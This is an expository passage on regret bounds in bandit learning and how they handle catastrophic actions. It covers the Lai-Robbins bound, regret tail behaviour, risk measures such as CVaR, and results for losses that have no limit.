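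Dann and colleagues prove more generally that, for any high-probability regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, some algorithm satisfies the bound on some problem while making infinitely many mistakes. The result doesn't show how often a particular low-regret algorithm takes the dangerous action.

### Expected regret is expected reward, counted from the benchmark

Taking expectations in the definition of regret gives

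$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Reg}(T)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a r(x_t,a)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The first term depends only on the contexts and the reward function. If the learner's actions do not influence the contexts, the contexts have the same distribution whichever learner is playing, so the first term is a constant $B$. The second term is the learner's expected total reward, because the noise averages out to zero. Therefore

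$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Reg}(T)] = B - \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}].$$

Lowering expected regret by some amount is the same as raising expected total reward by that amount. In the running example $B$ is 9,000, so a regret of 5,000 is another way of writing a reward of 4,000. (The argument fails if a catastrophe can end the process or change which contexts arrive later, since $B$ then depends on the learner.)

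For plain bandits, regret and total reward are well known to be equivalent measures. Lattimore and Szepesvari use regret because it makes results easier to state. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) also calls the two equivalent, but objects that regret "pays no attention to risk".

Decision theorists have the same result for a single choice. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, note that if one probability distribution describes a person's uncertainty, minimizing expected regret ranks the options exactly as maximizing expected utility does. In Savage's ladder example, if the old ladder is defective with probability $p$, using it has an expected utility of $1 - 11p$, while buying a new one always gives $-1$. Using the old ladder therefore has higher expected utility when $p$ is below 2/11. Its expected regret is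 $9p$, compared with $2(1-p)$ for buying, so it also has lower expected regret exactly when $p$ is below 2/11.

Expected regret therefore penalizes risk only as much as the rewards themselves do. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 1 with probability 0.999 and −499 with probability 0.001. The second action's mean reward is $0.999 - 0.499 = 0.5$, so a learner has no expected regret whichever it takes. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) concludes that maximizing expected reward is often not the most desirable objective. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) compares an algorithm designed only for low expected regret to an investment portfolio chosen only for its expected return. According to Lattimore and Szepesvari, the economist Harry Markowitz objected to such portfolios in 1952 because they tend to consist of a single stock.

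The equivalence requires a single probability distribution over everything unknown. Theorists often instead bound the worst-case expected regret over many possible reward functions, and the benchmark then differs between reward functions. Halpern and Leung illustrate the worst-case approach with a delivery robot that has fallen down a flight of stairs while carrying 1,000 cupcakes. Either one or ten of the cupcakes are broken, and the client will tolerate one but not ten.

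| Option | Payoff if one is broken | Payoff if ten are broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check first | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

Minimax regret favours checking, while a rule based only on the worst payoff favours going back, which cannot lose anything. The worst-case version of regret therefore departs from expected reward, but it is less cautious than the worst-payoff rule, as with Savage's ladder.

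The same happens in a single round of the running example if the learner has no idea whether the context is dangerous. If it commits with probability $p$, its expected regret is $1-p$ in an ordinary context and $1{,}000p$ in a dangerous one. The larger of the two is smallest at $p = 1/1{,}001$. A learner that minimizes its maximum expected regret therefore accepts a small risk of disaster, whereas one that follows the rule based on the worst payoff never commits.

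### Can the rewards carry the whole burden?

A defender of regret can accept all of this and reply that any concern about harm belongs in the rewards. The running example treats one disaster as equal to 1,000 missed gains. On that assumption, the two learners did equally badly, and anyone who thinks the second did worse should object to the figure of 1,000. If one disaster equaled 100,000 missed gains instead, the second learner's regret would be 500,000, while the first learner's would still be 5,000.

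This argument has a long tradition in decision theory. Lattimore and Szepesvari cite the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone who satisfies a set of axioms about rational choice under uncertainty chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Two such people can therefore differ only in the utilities they assign to outcomes. If the rewards are utilities in this sense, they already include all of the person's aversion to risk, and adding more would count it twice.

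Some researchers on safe learning accept the same premise. Liaw and Plaut distinguish models that add a separate safety constraint from models in which reward is the only objective and a learner must be safe to earn much of it. Their own model is the second kind.

The theorem, however, assigns utilities to whole outcomes, here complete runs. Regret also assumes that a run's utility is the sum of the rewards in its rounds. Under that assumption, the fifth disaster lowers the total by exactly as much as the first, and 1,000 ordinary successes offset either one. Someone may reject the sum without violating any of the axioms, for example because the first disaster destroys most of what there was to lose. To represent such cases, researchers sometimes multiply the rounds' chances of survival instead of adding rewards.

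Suppose, though, that adding is acceptable. The designer still has to choose a price.

### Choosing the price

A price implies a level of acceptable risk. Suppose the learner cannot tell the two kinds of context apart and knows only that a round is dangerous with probability $q$. If a disaster costs $D$, committing has an expected reward of $(1-q) - qD$, which is positive when

$$q < \frac{1}{D+1}.$$

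With $D = 1{,}000$, committing is worthwhile whenever the risk is below 1 in 1,001. With $D = 1{,}000{,}000$, the threshold is about one in a million. A designer who knows what risk is tolerable can use this formula in reverse to choose $D$. The number of rounds also matters, since a risk just below 1 in 1,001 leads to nearly 10,000 disasters over 10 million rounds.

The calculation is this easy because the model has two actions and known gains. Experiments in reinforcement learning show that a suitable penalty can be hard to find. In these experiments, the designer tries to keep some measure of harm below a limit by subtracting a fixed penalty for harm from the reward.

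*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tested penalty coefficients on a simulated walking robot. With a coefficient of 1, the robot earned a high reward but accumulated enormous harm, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) compared a range of coefficients on five simulated control tasks. Coefficients up to 0.1 often brought more reward and more violations, while coefficients of 1, 10 and 100 usually brought less reward and fewer violations. No coefficient worked well on all five tasks, and none was guaranteed to keep the harm within its limit.

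One reason is that the right penalty depends on how much reward is available. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found that the penalty had to be larger in tasks where the learner could get more reward, and that the same penalty often gave very poor results in less rewarding tasks. The paper also suggests that a large penalty may be harmful early in training, when the learner has little reward to offset it and may settle for avoiding violations.

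A proof can show that a suitable penalty exists without specifying it. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the best policy for a reward with penalties is also the best policy for the original constrained problem. One condition involves a parameter that the paper describes as hard to estimate without prior knowledge.

The learner can also adjust the penalty for missing a requirement as it goes. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the penalty coefficient increases after a period in which the learner fell short of the requirement and decreases after one in which the learner exceeded it. This works if failures are tolerable while the coefficient is adjusting, but if a single failure is catastrophic, the coefficient increases too late to prevent it.

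None of these experiments refutes the defence in principle, because a person may know how bad a harm is and still find that a particular training method works badly with a penalty of that size. But they do show that setting the penalty correctly can be difficult, even in simulations where the designer can try many penalties and nobody gets hurt.

### A fixed price and a growing horizon

Even if a catastrophe is assigned the correct loss, that loss does not affect whether regret is sublinear, as long as it stays fixed. If a run of $T$ rounds contains one loss of size $D$ and no other mistakes, its average regret is $D/T$. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the average drops below $\varepsilon$ once $T$ exceeds $D/\varepsilon$, so a larger $D$ only increases the number of rounds this takes. For example, a loss of a million contributes less than 0.001 per round after more than a billion rounds.

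If the single loss is as large as the horizon, its share of the average is always 1.

| Size of the single loss | Average regret, $T$ = 10,000 | $T$ = 10 million | $T$ = 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| $T$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single loss of size $T$ makes a run's regret linear in $T$, even if the learner takes the best action in every other round. Expected regret can still be sublinear if such runs are rare enough. For example, if one run in $\sqrt{T}$ contains such a loss, it adds only $\sqrt{T}$ to expected regret.

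The average loss per round can also go to zero while individual losses grow without limit, if they grow slowly enough and are far enough apart. In another example from *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, the learner loses $n$ at around round $e^n$ and nothing in between. By round 22,026 it has lost $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$, an average of 0.0025 per round.

Total regret includes the full loss assigned to every disaster, whereas dividing by $T$ hides the disasters, which is a good reason to report totals. But the total has a similar problem when we compare it with what the learner gained. Over 10 million rounds, 9 million gains are available, so five disasters with a loss of 1,000 each take away less than 0.1% of them. This comparison is appropriate if gains and harms really do add up. If they do not, because the people harmed are not the ones who benefit or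 because the loss is irreparable, a longer run of successes does not make the disasters more acceptable.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, conclude that the goal of sublinear regret "implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible". They ask instead for subconstant regret, meaning that the total must go to zero as the horizon $T$ grows. Regret against the best action can never decrease during a run, but *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that the comparison is between runs of different planned lengths. The designer knows $T$ in advance and makes the algorithm more careful when $T$ is larger.

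Suppose an algorithm's expected total regret over $T$ rounds is $10/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.1 for 10,000 rounds and 0.01 for a million. If each disaster adds 1,000 to the regret, the expected number of disasters in 10,000 rounds is at most 0.0001, so the chance of any disaster during the run is at most 1 in 10,000. For a million rounds, it is at most 1 in 100,000. The regret assigned to a disaster doesn't need to grow with $T$ here because the bound applies to the total regret.

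The learner in the running example cannot achieve this. If the two kinds of context are equally likely to be the dangerous one, the learner's first commitment has an expected regret of 500, however long the horizon is. Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the learner ask a mentor to show it which action to take, so it does not have to try dangerous actions itself.

### An infinite price

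Giving disasters an infinite penalty, so that no gain can offset them, makes the expected reward minus infinity for every policy that has any chance of disaster. A policy that causes a disaster once in a billion runs then gets the same score as one that causes a disaster in every second run. With a finite penalty, however large, their scores remain far apart. If the penalty is a trillion, the expected loss is 1,000 for the first policy and 500 billion for the second.

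Standard bandit theory does not cover this case, and Lattimore and Szepesvari assume throughout their book that every action has a finite mean reward. SquareCB, which gives every action some probability in every round, would have infinite expected regret as soon as a dangerous context arrived. So would any learner that tests a context that might be dangerous. If either kind of context could be the dangerous one, a learner can be sure of finite expected regret only by always abstaining, which gives up every gain.

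Another possibility is to rank policies by their chance of disaster and use reward only to break ties. This does distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-two chance. But no amount of reward can then offset even a tiny increase in risk, so always abstaining ranks above a hugely beneficial policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster.

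## How often does a low-regret learner take the dangerous action?

Low regret limits how often a learner can take a bad action, but the learner must still try it sometimes, because it might be the best one. Lai and Robbins (1985) calculated how many times a learner must try a bad action in the plain bandit.

### The Lai-Robbins bound

The bound applies to a class of possible reward distributions, such as all normal distributions with variance 1. A learner is consistent on the class if, on every problem in it, the expected number of times it takes each inferior action grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$, even $T^{0.01}$. This condition excludes a learner that always takes the first action, which has no regret when that action is the best and linear regret otherwise.

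For a consistent learner and any inferior action $a$,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\ln T}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\mathcal{K}_a},$$

where $N_a(T)$ is the number of times the learner takes $a$ in $T$ rounds. The quantity $\mathcal{K}_a$ measures how easily observations can rule out that $a$ is the best action. It is the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution of $a$ and any distribution in the class with a mean above that of the best action. The KL divergence is the average evidence that one observation from the first distribution provides against the second, measured as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities.

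For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means $\Delta$ apart, the divergence is $\Delta^2/2$. An inferior action with gap $\Delta$ therefore needs about $2\ln T/\Delta^2$ tries. At a horizon of one million, the formula gives these figures:

| Gap | Tries | Regret from those tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,763 | 276 |
| 1 | 28 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2.8 |

Lai and Robbins proved the bound for families of distributions with one parameter. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, give a short proof that works for any class of distributions with well-defined means. They compare the original problem with a changed one in which $a$ is the best action and every other action stays the same. A consistent learner must take $a$ rarely in the original problem and almost always in the changed one, and only observations of $a$ can tell it which problem it faces. The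 proof turns this into an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]\times \text{KL}\;\ge\;\text{kl}\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{T},\,\frac{\mathbb{E}'[N_a(T)]}{T}\right).$$

KL is the divergence between the two distributions of $a$, and $\mathbb{E}'$ is the expectation in the changed problem. The left side is the total evidence the learner collects. The right side is the divergence between two biased coins whose chances of heads are the shares of rounds the learner spends on $a$ in the two problems. One share is close to 0 and the other is extremely close to 1, so the right side grows like $\ln T$.

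The inequality also holds at a fixed horizon. Suppose there are two actions with unit-variance noise, and a learner makes at most 100 mistakes on average in a million rounds when the second action is better by 1. The right side is then at least about $\ln 10{,}000 - \ln 2 = 8.5$. When the second action is worse by 1, its mean is 2 lower than in the first problem, so each try provides 2 units of evidence. The learner must then try this inferior action at least about 4.3 times on average.

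If no distribution in the class would make $a$ the best action, $\mathcal{K}_a$ is infinite and the bound does not require the learner to try $a$. A designer who knows in advance that a dangerous action is never worth taking can remove it. The bound matters when the action might be either harmful or the best one available, as with committing in an unfamiliar context.

### What the asymptotic bound does not show

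A low-regret learner can't avoid a very bad action in most runs, even though the figure of 0.28 tries for a gap of 10 suggests that it could. Until the learner first tries an action, its observations have the same distribution whether that action is 10 worse than the alternative or 1 better, so the chance that it never tries the action is the same in both problems.

Suppose again that a learner makes at most 100 mistakes on average in a million rounds when the action is better by 1. A run in which it never tries the action contains a million mistakes, so at most 1 in 10,000 runs can be like this. Until the learner tries the action, it can't tell whether the action is better by 1 or worse by 10 or 1,000, so in the worse cases it must also try the action at least once in at least 9,999 of 10,000 runs. For a gap of 1,000, the Lai-Robbins formula reaches one try only when $\ln T$ is 500,000,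 but the learner still has to make the one observation that would be enough to reveal such a bad action.

For small gaps, the formula can be far too high. With a gap of 0.01, it gives about 156,000 tries in 2,500 rounds. Garivier and colleagues describe three phases. At first, the learner takes all actions about equally often and regret grows almost linearly. Then it begins to distinguish between the actions, and only in the last phase does regret grow logarithmically. They prove that if $T$ is at most $1/(8\mathcal{K}_a)$, a learner that takes the best action at least as often as random choice would must spend at least $T/(2K)$ rounds on each inferior action. Here, that is at least 625 of the first 2,500 rounds.

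Garivier and colleagues also simulated Thompson sampling, which takes each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. With six actions whose success rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.05, its regret was below the lower bound except at extremely long horizons. This is possible because the bound applies only to the limit of a ratio, and terms that vanish in the limit can still be large after a million rounds.

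### A disaster that rarely happens

The normal distribution also makes danger easy to detect, because an action with a terrible mean has terrible outcomes nearly every time. Suppose instead that committing pays 1 with probability 0.9999 and −100,000 otherwise, in every context, while abstaining still pays 0. The mean reward of committing is

$$0.9999\times 1 - 0.0001\times 100{,}000 \approx -9.$$

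The chance of no disaster in 1,000 tries is $0.9999^{1{,}000}\approx 0.90$. So in about nine runs out of ten, the learner has seen 1,000 rewards of exactly 1, and committing looks clearly better than abstaining. It would need about 30,000 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a disaster, and that many tries would cause three disasters on average.

For a gap of 9, the unit-variance formula gives about a third of a try at a horizon of one million. But the standard deviation of these rewards is about 1,000, so that formula doesn't apply. A more suitable class contains all distributions with the same two rewards and any probability of disaster. Committing would be better than abstaining if disasters occurred less than about once in 100,000 tries. The KL divergence between a disaster probability of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 100,000 is only 0.00014, so the Lai-Robbins formula gives

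$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{0.00014}\approx 98{,}500$$

tries, with about ten disasters. As an asymptotic figure this is only a rough guide, but it is nearly 300,000 times the figure from the unit-variance formula.

A greedy learner would have fewer disasters. Suppose it starts by committing and keeps committing as long as its average reward is positive. A disaster in the first 100,000 tries makes the average negative, and the learner then abstains permanently, so it almost always stops after one disaster.

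However, this learner is not consistent. If disasters happened once in 200,000 tries, committing would have a mean reward of about 0.5 per round, but in 39 per cent of runs the greedy learner would have a disaster in its first 100,000 tries and then stop committing. A learner that does well on both problems has to try committing again after a disaster to find out whether it was bad luck, and these further tries cause the additional disasters.

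These calculations assume that the designer knows how large a disaster can be. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, note that logarithmic regret is impossible if the class of reward distributions is unrestricted. This is because a change in the distribution that is too small to detect can move the mean by any amount. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion lowers the mean by 1,000, but a learner that tries the action a million times has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the loss.

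### Can varied contexts replace deliberate trials?

A contextual bandit learner may not need to try inferior actions on purpose. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest estimated reward in the current context. One of their motives is medicine, where it may be unethical to give a patient any treatment except the one that currently looks best. They prove that with two actions and sufficiently varied contexts, this learner has regret of order $\log T$, which no algorithm can beat by more than a constant factor.

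In the main version of the result, each action's mean reward is a linear function of the context. The contexts come independently from one distribution and have limited size, and few of them lie where the two actions are almost equally good. The most important condition is covariate diversity. For every vector $u$, it requires

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbb{1}\{X^{\top}u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0>0,$$

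where $X$ is a random context and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix. In other words, if a flat boundary through the origin divides the contexts into two halves, the contexts in each half must still vary in every direction.

The learner's estimates always create such a boundary, with the first action looking better on one side and the second on the other. Each action therefore looks best in at least a fixed share of rounds, however wrong the estimates are. The contexts in those rounds vary enough for the learner to correct its estimates.

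Suppose the context is a number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and committing has a mean reward equal to that number. By committing in positive contexts, the learner finds that the mean reward rises along a line through zero. It can then infer, without trying it, that committing in negative contexts would have a negative mean reward.

Covariate diversity excludes some of the problems that matter most for safety. It implies that each action is at least as good as the other in a fixed share of contexts, so it rules out the rare-disaster action, whose mean reward is −9 in every context. The condition also fails in the running example if rewards in the two kinds of context are unrelated, because the learner then can't learn about dangerous contexts from ordinary ones.

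The linearity assumption can matter just as much. If committing in the numerical example led to a loss of 1,000 in contexts above 0.9, a learner that had seen only smaller positive contexts would extend the line and commit there. If losses have no limit, an algorithm may need to avoid exploring far from familiar contexts.

Without covariate diversity, the greedy learner can settle on a bad policy in some runs and have linear regret. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedy and uses the observed contexts and rewards to test whether its estimates are improving fast enough. If they are not, it switches to an algorithm that explores. The decision-maker can also discard the action that lacks varied observations. This lets a person rule out an action as too dangerous before the algorithm starts testing it deliberately.

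Bastani and colleagues cite a later comparison by other researchers, in which the greedy method had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. Deliberate exploration therefore often seems unnecessary for low regret. But the comparison ranked algorithms by cumulative regret, so it does not show how any of them would handle a catastrophic action.

### How much regret varies between runs

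The Lai-Robbins bound concerns the average number of tries over many runs. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, examine how much regret varies from one run to another. They study what they call optimized algorithms, which achieve the bound exactly on every problem in a class. One is KL-UCB (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"). For each action, it calculates the highest mean reward that is still plausible given the observations, then takes the action with the highest value. This value slowly rises for actions that the algorithm neglects, so it eventually tries them again.

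For many classes of continuous rewards, including normal distributions with a known variance, Fan and Glynn prove that the regret $R(T)$ of any optimized algorithm satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(R(T)>x)\approx\frac{1}{x}$$

for $x$ between a small power of $T$ and a fixed share of $T$. The symbol $\approx$ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that goes to 1, so the result gives the right power of $x$ but not the constant. This is the tail of a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that it has no mean. Here, the finite horizon cuts the tail off.

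If the probability of regret above $x$ were exactly $1/x$, one run in 1,000 would have regret above 1,000, and one in 100,000 would have regret above 100,000. Runs with regret between 1,000 and 10,000 would add as much to expected regret as runs with regret between 100,000 and a million. The tail could hardly be heavier without making expected regret grow faster than logarithmically. Expected regret is also a poor guide to higher moments. For these algorithms, the average of the squared regret grows roughly in proportion to $T$, while the square of the average grows only like $(\ln T)^2$.

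These bad runs usually begin with bad luck. If the best action has low rewards in its first few tries, the learner concludes that it is inferior and returns to it so rarely that the mistake can last for most of the run. With unit-variance normal rewards, suppose that the best action's observed average is $D$ below the mean of the second-best action. The learner then takes the best action only about $2\ln T/D^2$ times in $T$ rounds. If the true gap is $\Delta$, all of those rewards together must average $D+\Delta$ below their true mean. Ignoring factors that change more slowly, the probability of that is

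$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\ln T}{D^2}\cdot\frac{(D+\Delta)^2}{2}\right)=T^{-(1+\Delta/D)^2}.$$

With a gap of 1, the exponent is −4 for $D=1$ and −1.21 for $D=10$, and it approaches −1 as $D$ grows. Each observation in a worse start is less likely, but fewer of them are needed to mislead the learner for the whole run.

The opposite mistake, overrating an inferior action, is much less likely over a long run. It causes regret proportional to $T$ only if the inferior action gives unusually high rewards over a number of tries proportional to $T$, and the probability of that falls exponentially in $T$. Fan and Glynn prove that when an optimized algorithm has very high regret, the observed average rewards of the inferior actions are still close to their true means.

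In the running example, an unlucky start would cause missed gains, not disasters. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, so it can't have an unlucky start, but committing in ordinary contexts can if its rewards are noisy. The rare-disaster example has the opposite problem, because committing looks good until the first disaster. The probability of seeing no disaster falls exponentially with the number of tries, but so slowly that it is still 0.37 after 10,000. The limit that Fan and Glynn study is therefore a poor guide to shorter runs with rare disasters.

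The tail is somewhat lighter for rewards that are either 0 or 1. If KL-UCB chooses between actions with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability of a regret above $x$ falls roughly like $x^{-1.32}$. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.5, the exponent is −1.03, so the tail is almost as heavy as the Cauchy tail.

Wrong assumptions about the rewards can make the tail even heavier. If KL-UCB assumes normal rewards with variance 1 but the true variance is 2, expected regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ or faster. Fan and Glynn find a similar effect when an action's successive rewards are correlated but the algorithm treats them as independent, because the correlation makes several bad rewards in a row more likely.

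### What more exploration buys

Fan and Glynn make the tail lighter by having KL-UCB explore more. Multiplying its exploration by $1+b$ raises the expected number of times it tries each inferior action by the same factor in the long run, but the probability of a regret above $x$ then falls at least as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$, again ignoring slower factors.

With $b=1$, a gap of 1 and a million rounds, the algorithm tries the inferior action about 55 times instead of 28. The probability of a regret above 100,000 falls from on the order of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion. Expected regret also stays logarithmic if the reward variance is up to twice what the algorithm assumes. Fan and Glynn prove that, in the long run, no algorithm can guarantee such a light tail throughout the class with fewer tries.

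Doubling the number of tries does little harm if the inferior action is only slightly worse. In the rare-disaster example, the same formula gives about 197,000 tries and 20 disasters in a million rounds, compared with 98,500 tries and ten disasters before. The extra exploration makes the learner less likely to give up on a good action, but it requires taking bad actions more often. If the tries do serious harm, the designer may need to set a separate limit on that harm.

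Fan and Glynn's upper bounds for KL-UCB rely on families of distributions with one parameter. Panda and Agrawal generalize KL-UCB to much broader classes, including all distributions on a known interval and heavy-tailed distributions with a known limit on, for example, the average squared reward. They prove that the generalized algorithm still achieves the Lai-Robbins bound, and that the probability of taking the second-best action more than $x$ times falls at least about as fast as $1/x$.

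For the two classes just mentioned, the true rate may be faster, but Panda and Agrawal don't determine by how much. They find the exact rate when rewards can take only a finite set of known values. The rare-disaster example meets this condition if the designer knows that the only possible loss is 100,000. If a disaster could be of any size, the exact rate would no longer apply, and even a known limit on the loss would give only the upper bound.

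### Measuring risk instead of the mean

Another approach is to change what counts as the best action. Fan and Glynn present their results as a reason to take an interest in research that ranks actions by a measure of risk instead of the mean. One such measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward in the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $q(u)$ is the reward at the bottom share $u$ of the distribution, then

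$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(u)\,du.$$

In the rare-disaster example, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes consist of all the disasters and enough ordinary successes to make up the rest. Their average is

$$\frac{0.0001\times(-100{,}000)+0.0499\times 1}{0.05}\approx -199.$$

The value at risk, which is the reward at the 5 per cent point, is 1. It does not reflect disasters, because they are much rarer than 1 in 20.

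A common version of mean-variance is the variance minus $\rho$ times the mean, where lower is better and the designer chooses $\rho$ to set how much the mean matters. Mean-variance regret is the learner's mean-variance minus the lowest mean-variance of any action. The table compares these measures for two probabilities of disaster.

| Measure | Abstaining | Committing, disaster 1 in 10,000 | Committing, disaster 1 in 200,000 | Estimate after 1,000 tries without a disaster |
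|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0 | −9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0 | −199 | −9 | 1 |
| Mean-variance, $\rho=1$ | 0 | about 1,000,000 | about 50,000 | −1 |

With one disaster in 10,000 tries, all three measures favour abstaining, so ordinary regret already identifies the right action. When disasters are 20 times rarer, the mean favours committing, but the other two measures still favour abstaining. Mean-variance would favour committing only if $\rho$ were above about 100,000.

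Variance also penalizes rare large gains. An action that usually gives a reward of −1 but gives 100,000 once in 10,000 tries has the same variance as the rare-disaster action, even though its mean is about 9. CVaR for the worst 5 per cent doesn't penalize these gains, because it ignores how good the best outcomes are. So a learner that uses it can reject a very valuable action because of a small loss that occurs 5 per cent of the time.

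The last column of the table shows that, until the first disaster, a learner that estimates either risk measure directly from its data will prefer to commit, just as it would with the mean. To be more cautious, it has to allow for disasters it hasn't seen. After 1,000 tries without one, a disaster probability of up to about 0.003 is still plausible at the 95 per cent confidence level. With a loss of 100,000, the mean reward could then be as low as −298. This calculation again requires the designer to know how large the loss could be.

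One can also apply CVaR to the total regret of whole runs. Suppose the probability of a regret above $x$ is $1/x$, with regret capped at one million. The worst 0.1% of runs then have an average regret of about 7,900. If the probability is $1/x^2$ instead, that average is about 63. This version of CVaR would reveal the heavy tail that Fan and Glynn found, but it would still count 1,000 missed gains in the running example the same as one disaster.

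## Can regret stay low when losses have no limit?

The calculations for the rare-disaster example work only if the designer knows how large a loss can be. Liaw and Plaut drop that requirement and put no lower limit on the reward for committing. They prove that regret can still be sublinear if similar contexts have similar rewards and committing is known to be beneficial in at least one context.

### Heaven or Hell

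Liaw and Plaut use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why the learner needs an assumption of this kind. One of two actions gives an enormous reward, the other causes an enormous loss, and the learner can't tell in advance which is which. If the reward and the loss are both of size $D$, and each action is equally likely to be the good one, then any strategy for the first choice has an expected regret of $D$. Since $D$ can be as large as we like, no learner can guarantee a bound on its expected regret.

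In the version in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the first choice also determines all future reward, because one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. That paper sorts the assumptions that avoid this problem into three kinds: every error is recoverable, the learner has prior knowledge of the danger, or it can get outside help, for example from a mentor. Liaw and Plaut give their learner a small amount of prior knowledge, namely that abstaining is safe and that committing works in familiar situations.

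With a safe default, the learner can always avoid Hell. If it always abstains, its regret is at most 1 per round, because committing never gains more than 1, but its total regret can be linear in $T$. To do better, the learner has to find out where committing is worthwhile, and abstaining gives it no information about that.

### Distance as a measure of danger

In the model, a context is a list of $n$ numbers, or a point $x$ in $n$-dimensional space. The origin represents a completely familiar situation, and a context's distance from the origin, $\|x\|$, measures how unfamiliar it is.

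Writing $r(x,1)$ for the mean reward of committing in context $x$, the two assumptions are

$$r(0,1)>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad |r(x,1)-r(x',1)|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The second is the Lipschitz condition. Together, the two conditions imply that $r(x,1) > -L\|x\|$. With $L=1$, committing has a mean loss of less than 10 at distance 10 and less than 1,000 at distance 1,000. Losses are therefore limited at any given distance but not overall.

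Regret can stay logarithmic even when losses have no limit, if very large losses are exponentially rare. *Finite-time Regret Bound of a Bandit Algorithm for the Semi-bounded Support Model* (Honda and Takemura, 2012) proves this for plain bandits whose realized rewards are at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The lower bound on the number of tries is also the same whether or not the learner knows the worst possible reward. The upper limit of 1 helps because it rules out a tiny, undetectable chance of a huge gain that would make a bad action the best one. Each action in that problem has a single finite mean, so one try has a finite expected loss. But with contexts at ever greater distances, the mean itself can fall without limit, and the expected loss from one try can be infinite.

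### A careless first commitment

In Theorem 4.1, Liaw and Plaut assume that contexts are drawn independently from a distribution and that their average distance from the origin is infinite. They show that for any such distribution, there is a reward function that gives infinite expected regret to every learner that commits in the first round regardless of the context.

The proof uses the reward function $r(x,1)=1-L\|x\|$. Committing in the first context $x_1$ has a regret of at least $0-(1-L\|x_1\|)$, and regret in later rounds is never negative. Therefore

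$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Reg}(T)]\;\ge\; L\,\mathbb{E}\|x_1\|-1=\infty.$$

Suppose the context is a single number from a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with scale 1, and $L=1$. Half of all contexts then lie within a distance of 1 from 0, where committing is beneficial, so a careless first commitment often does no harm. But contexts at distances between 10 and 100 add about 1.5 to the average distance, and each further tenfold range adds about the same, so the average distance is infinite.

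The result also holds if the learner commits in the first round with some fixed probability, or if it abstains for a fixed number of rounds before its first careless commitment. It therefore covers $\tau$-greedy, which chooses at random in its early rounds. It does not cover contexts whose average distance is finite, because a single commitment then has an expected loss below $L$ times that average. For normally distributed contexts with a variance of 5, that average is about 1.8.

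### When every context is unfamiliar

Caution can't help if no context is safe to learn in. In Theorem 4.2, every context lies at distance $T$ from the origin, where $T$ is the time horizon, so contexts become less familiar as the horizon grows. Liaw and Plaut show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this setting.

They consider two reward functions. Under $r^+$, committing always gives a mean reward of 1. Under $r^-$, it gives $1-L\|x\|$, which is $1-LT$ at distance $T$. Assume $T > 1/L$, so that committing at this distance is harmful under $r^-$.

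Let $p$ be the probability that the learner commits at least once during the run. Until it first commits, it has learned nothing about the reward for committing, so $p$ is the same under both functions. Under $r^-$, a learner that ever commits loses at least $LT-1$, so its expected regret is at least $p(LT-1)$. Under $r^+$, a learner that never commits misses a gain of 1 in every round, so its expected regret is at least $(1-p)T$. The average of these two lower bounds is

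$$p\cdot\frac{LT-1}{2}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{T}{2}\;\ge\;\min\!\left(\frac{LT-1}{2},\,\frac{T}{2}\right),$$

because a weighted average can't be lower than the smaller of the two amounts. The right side grows in proportion to $T$, and the learner's expected regret is at least that large under one of the two functions.

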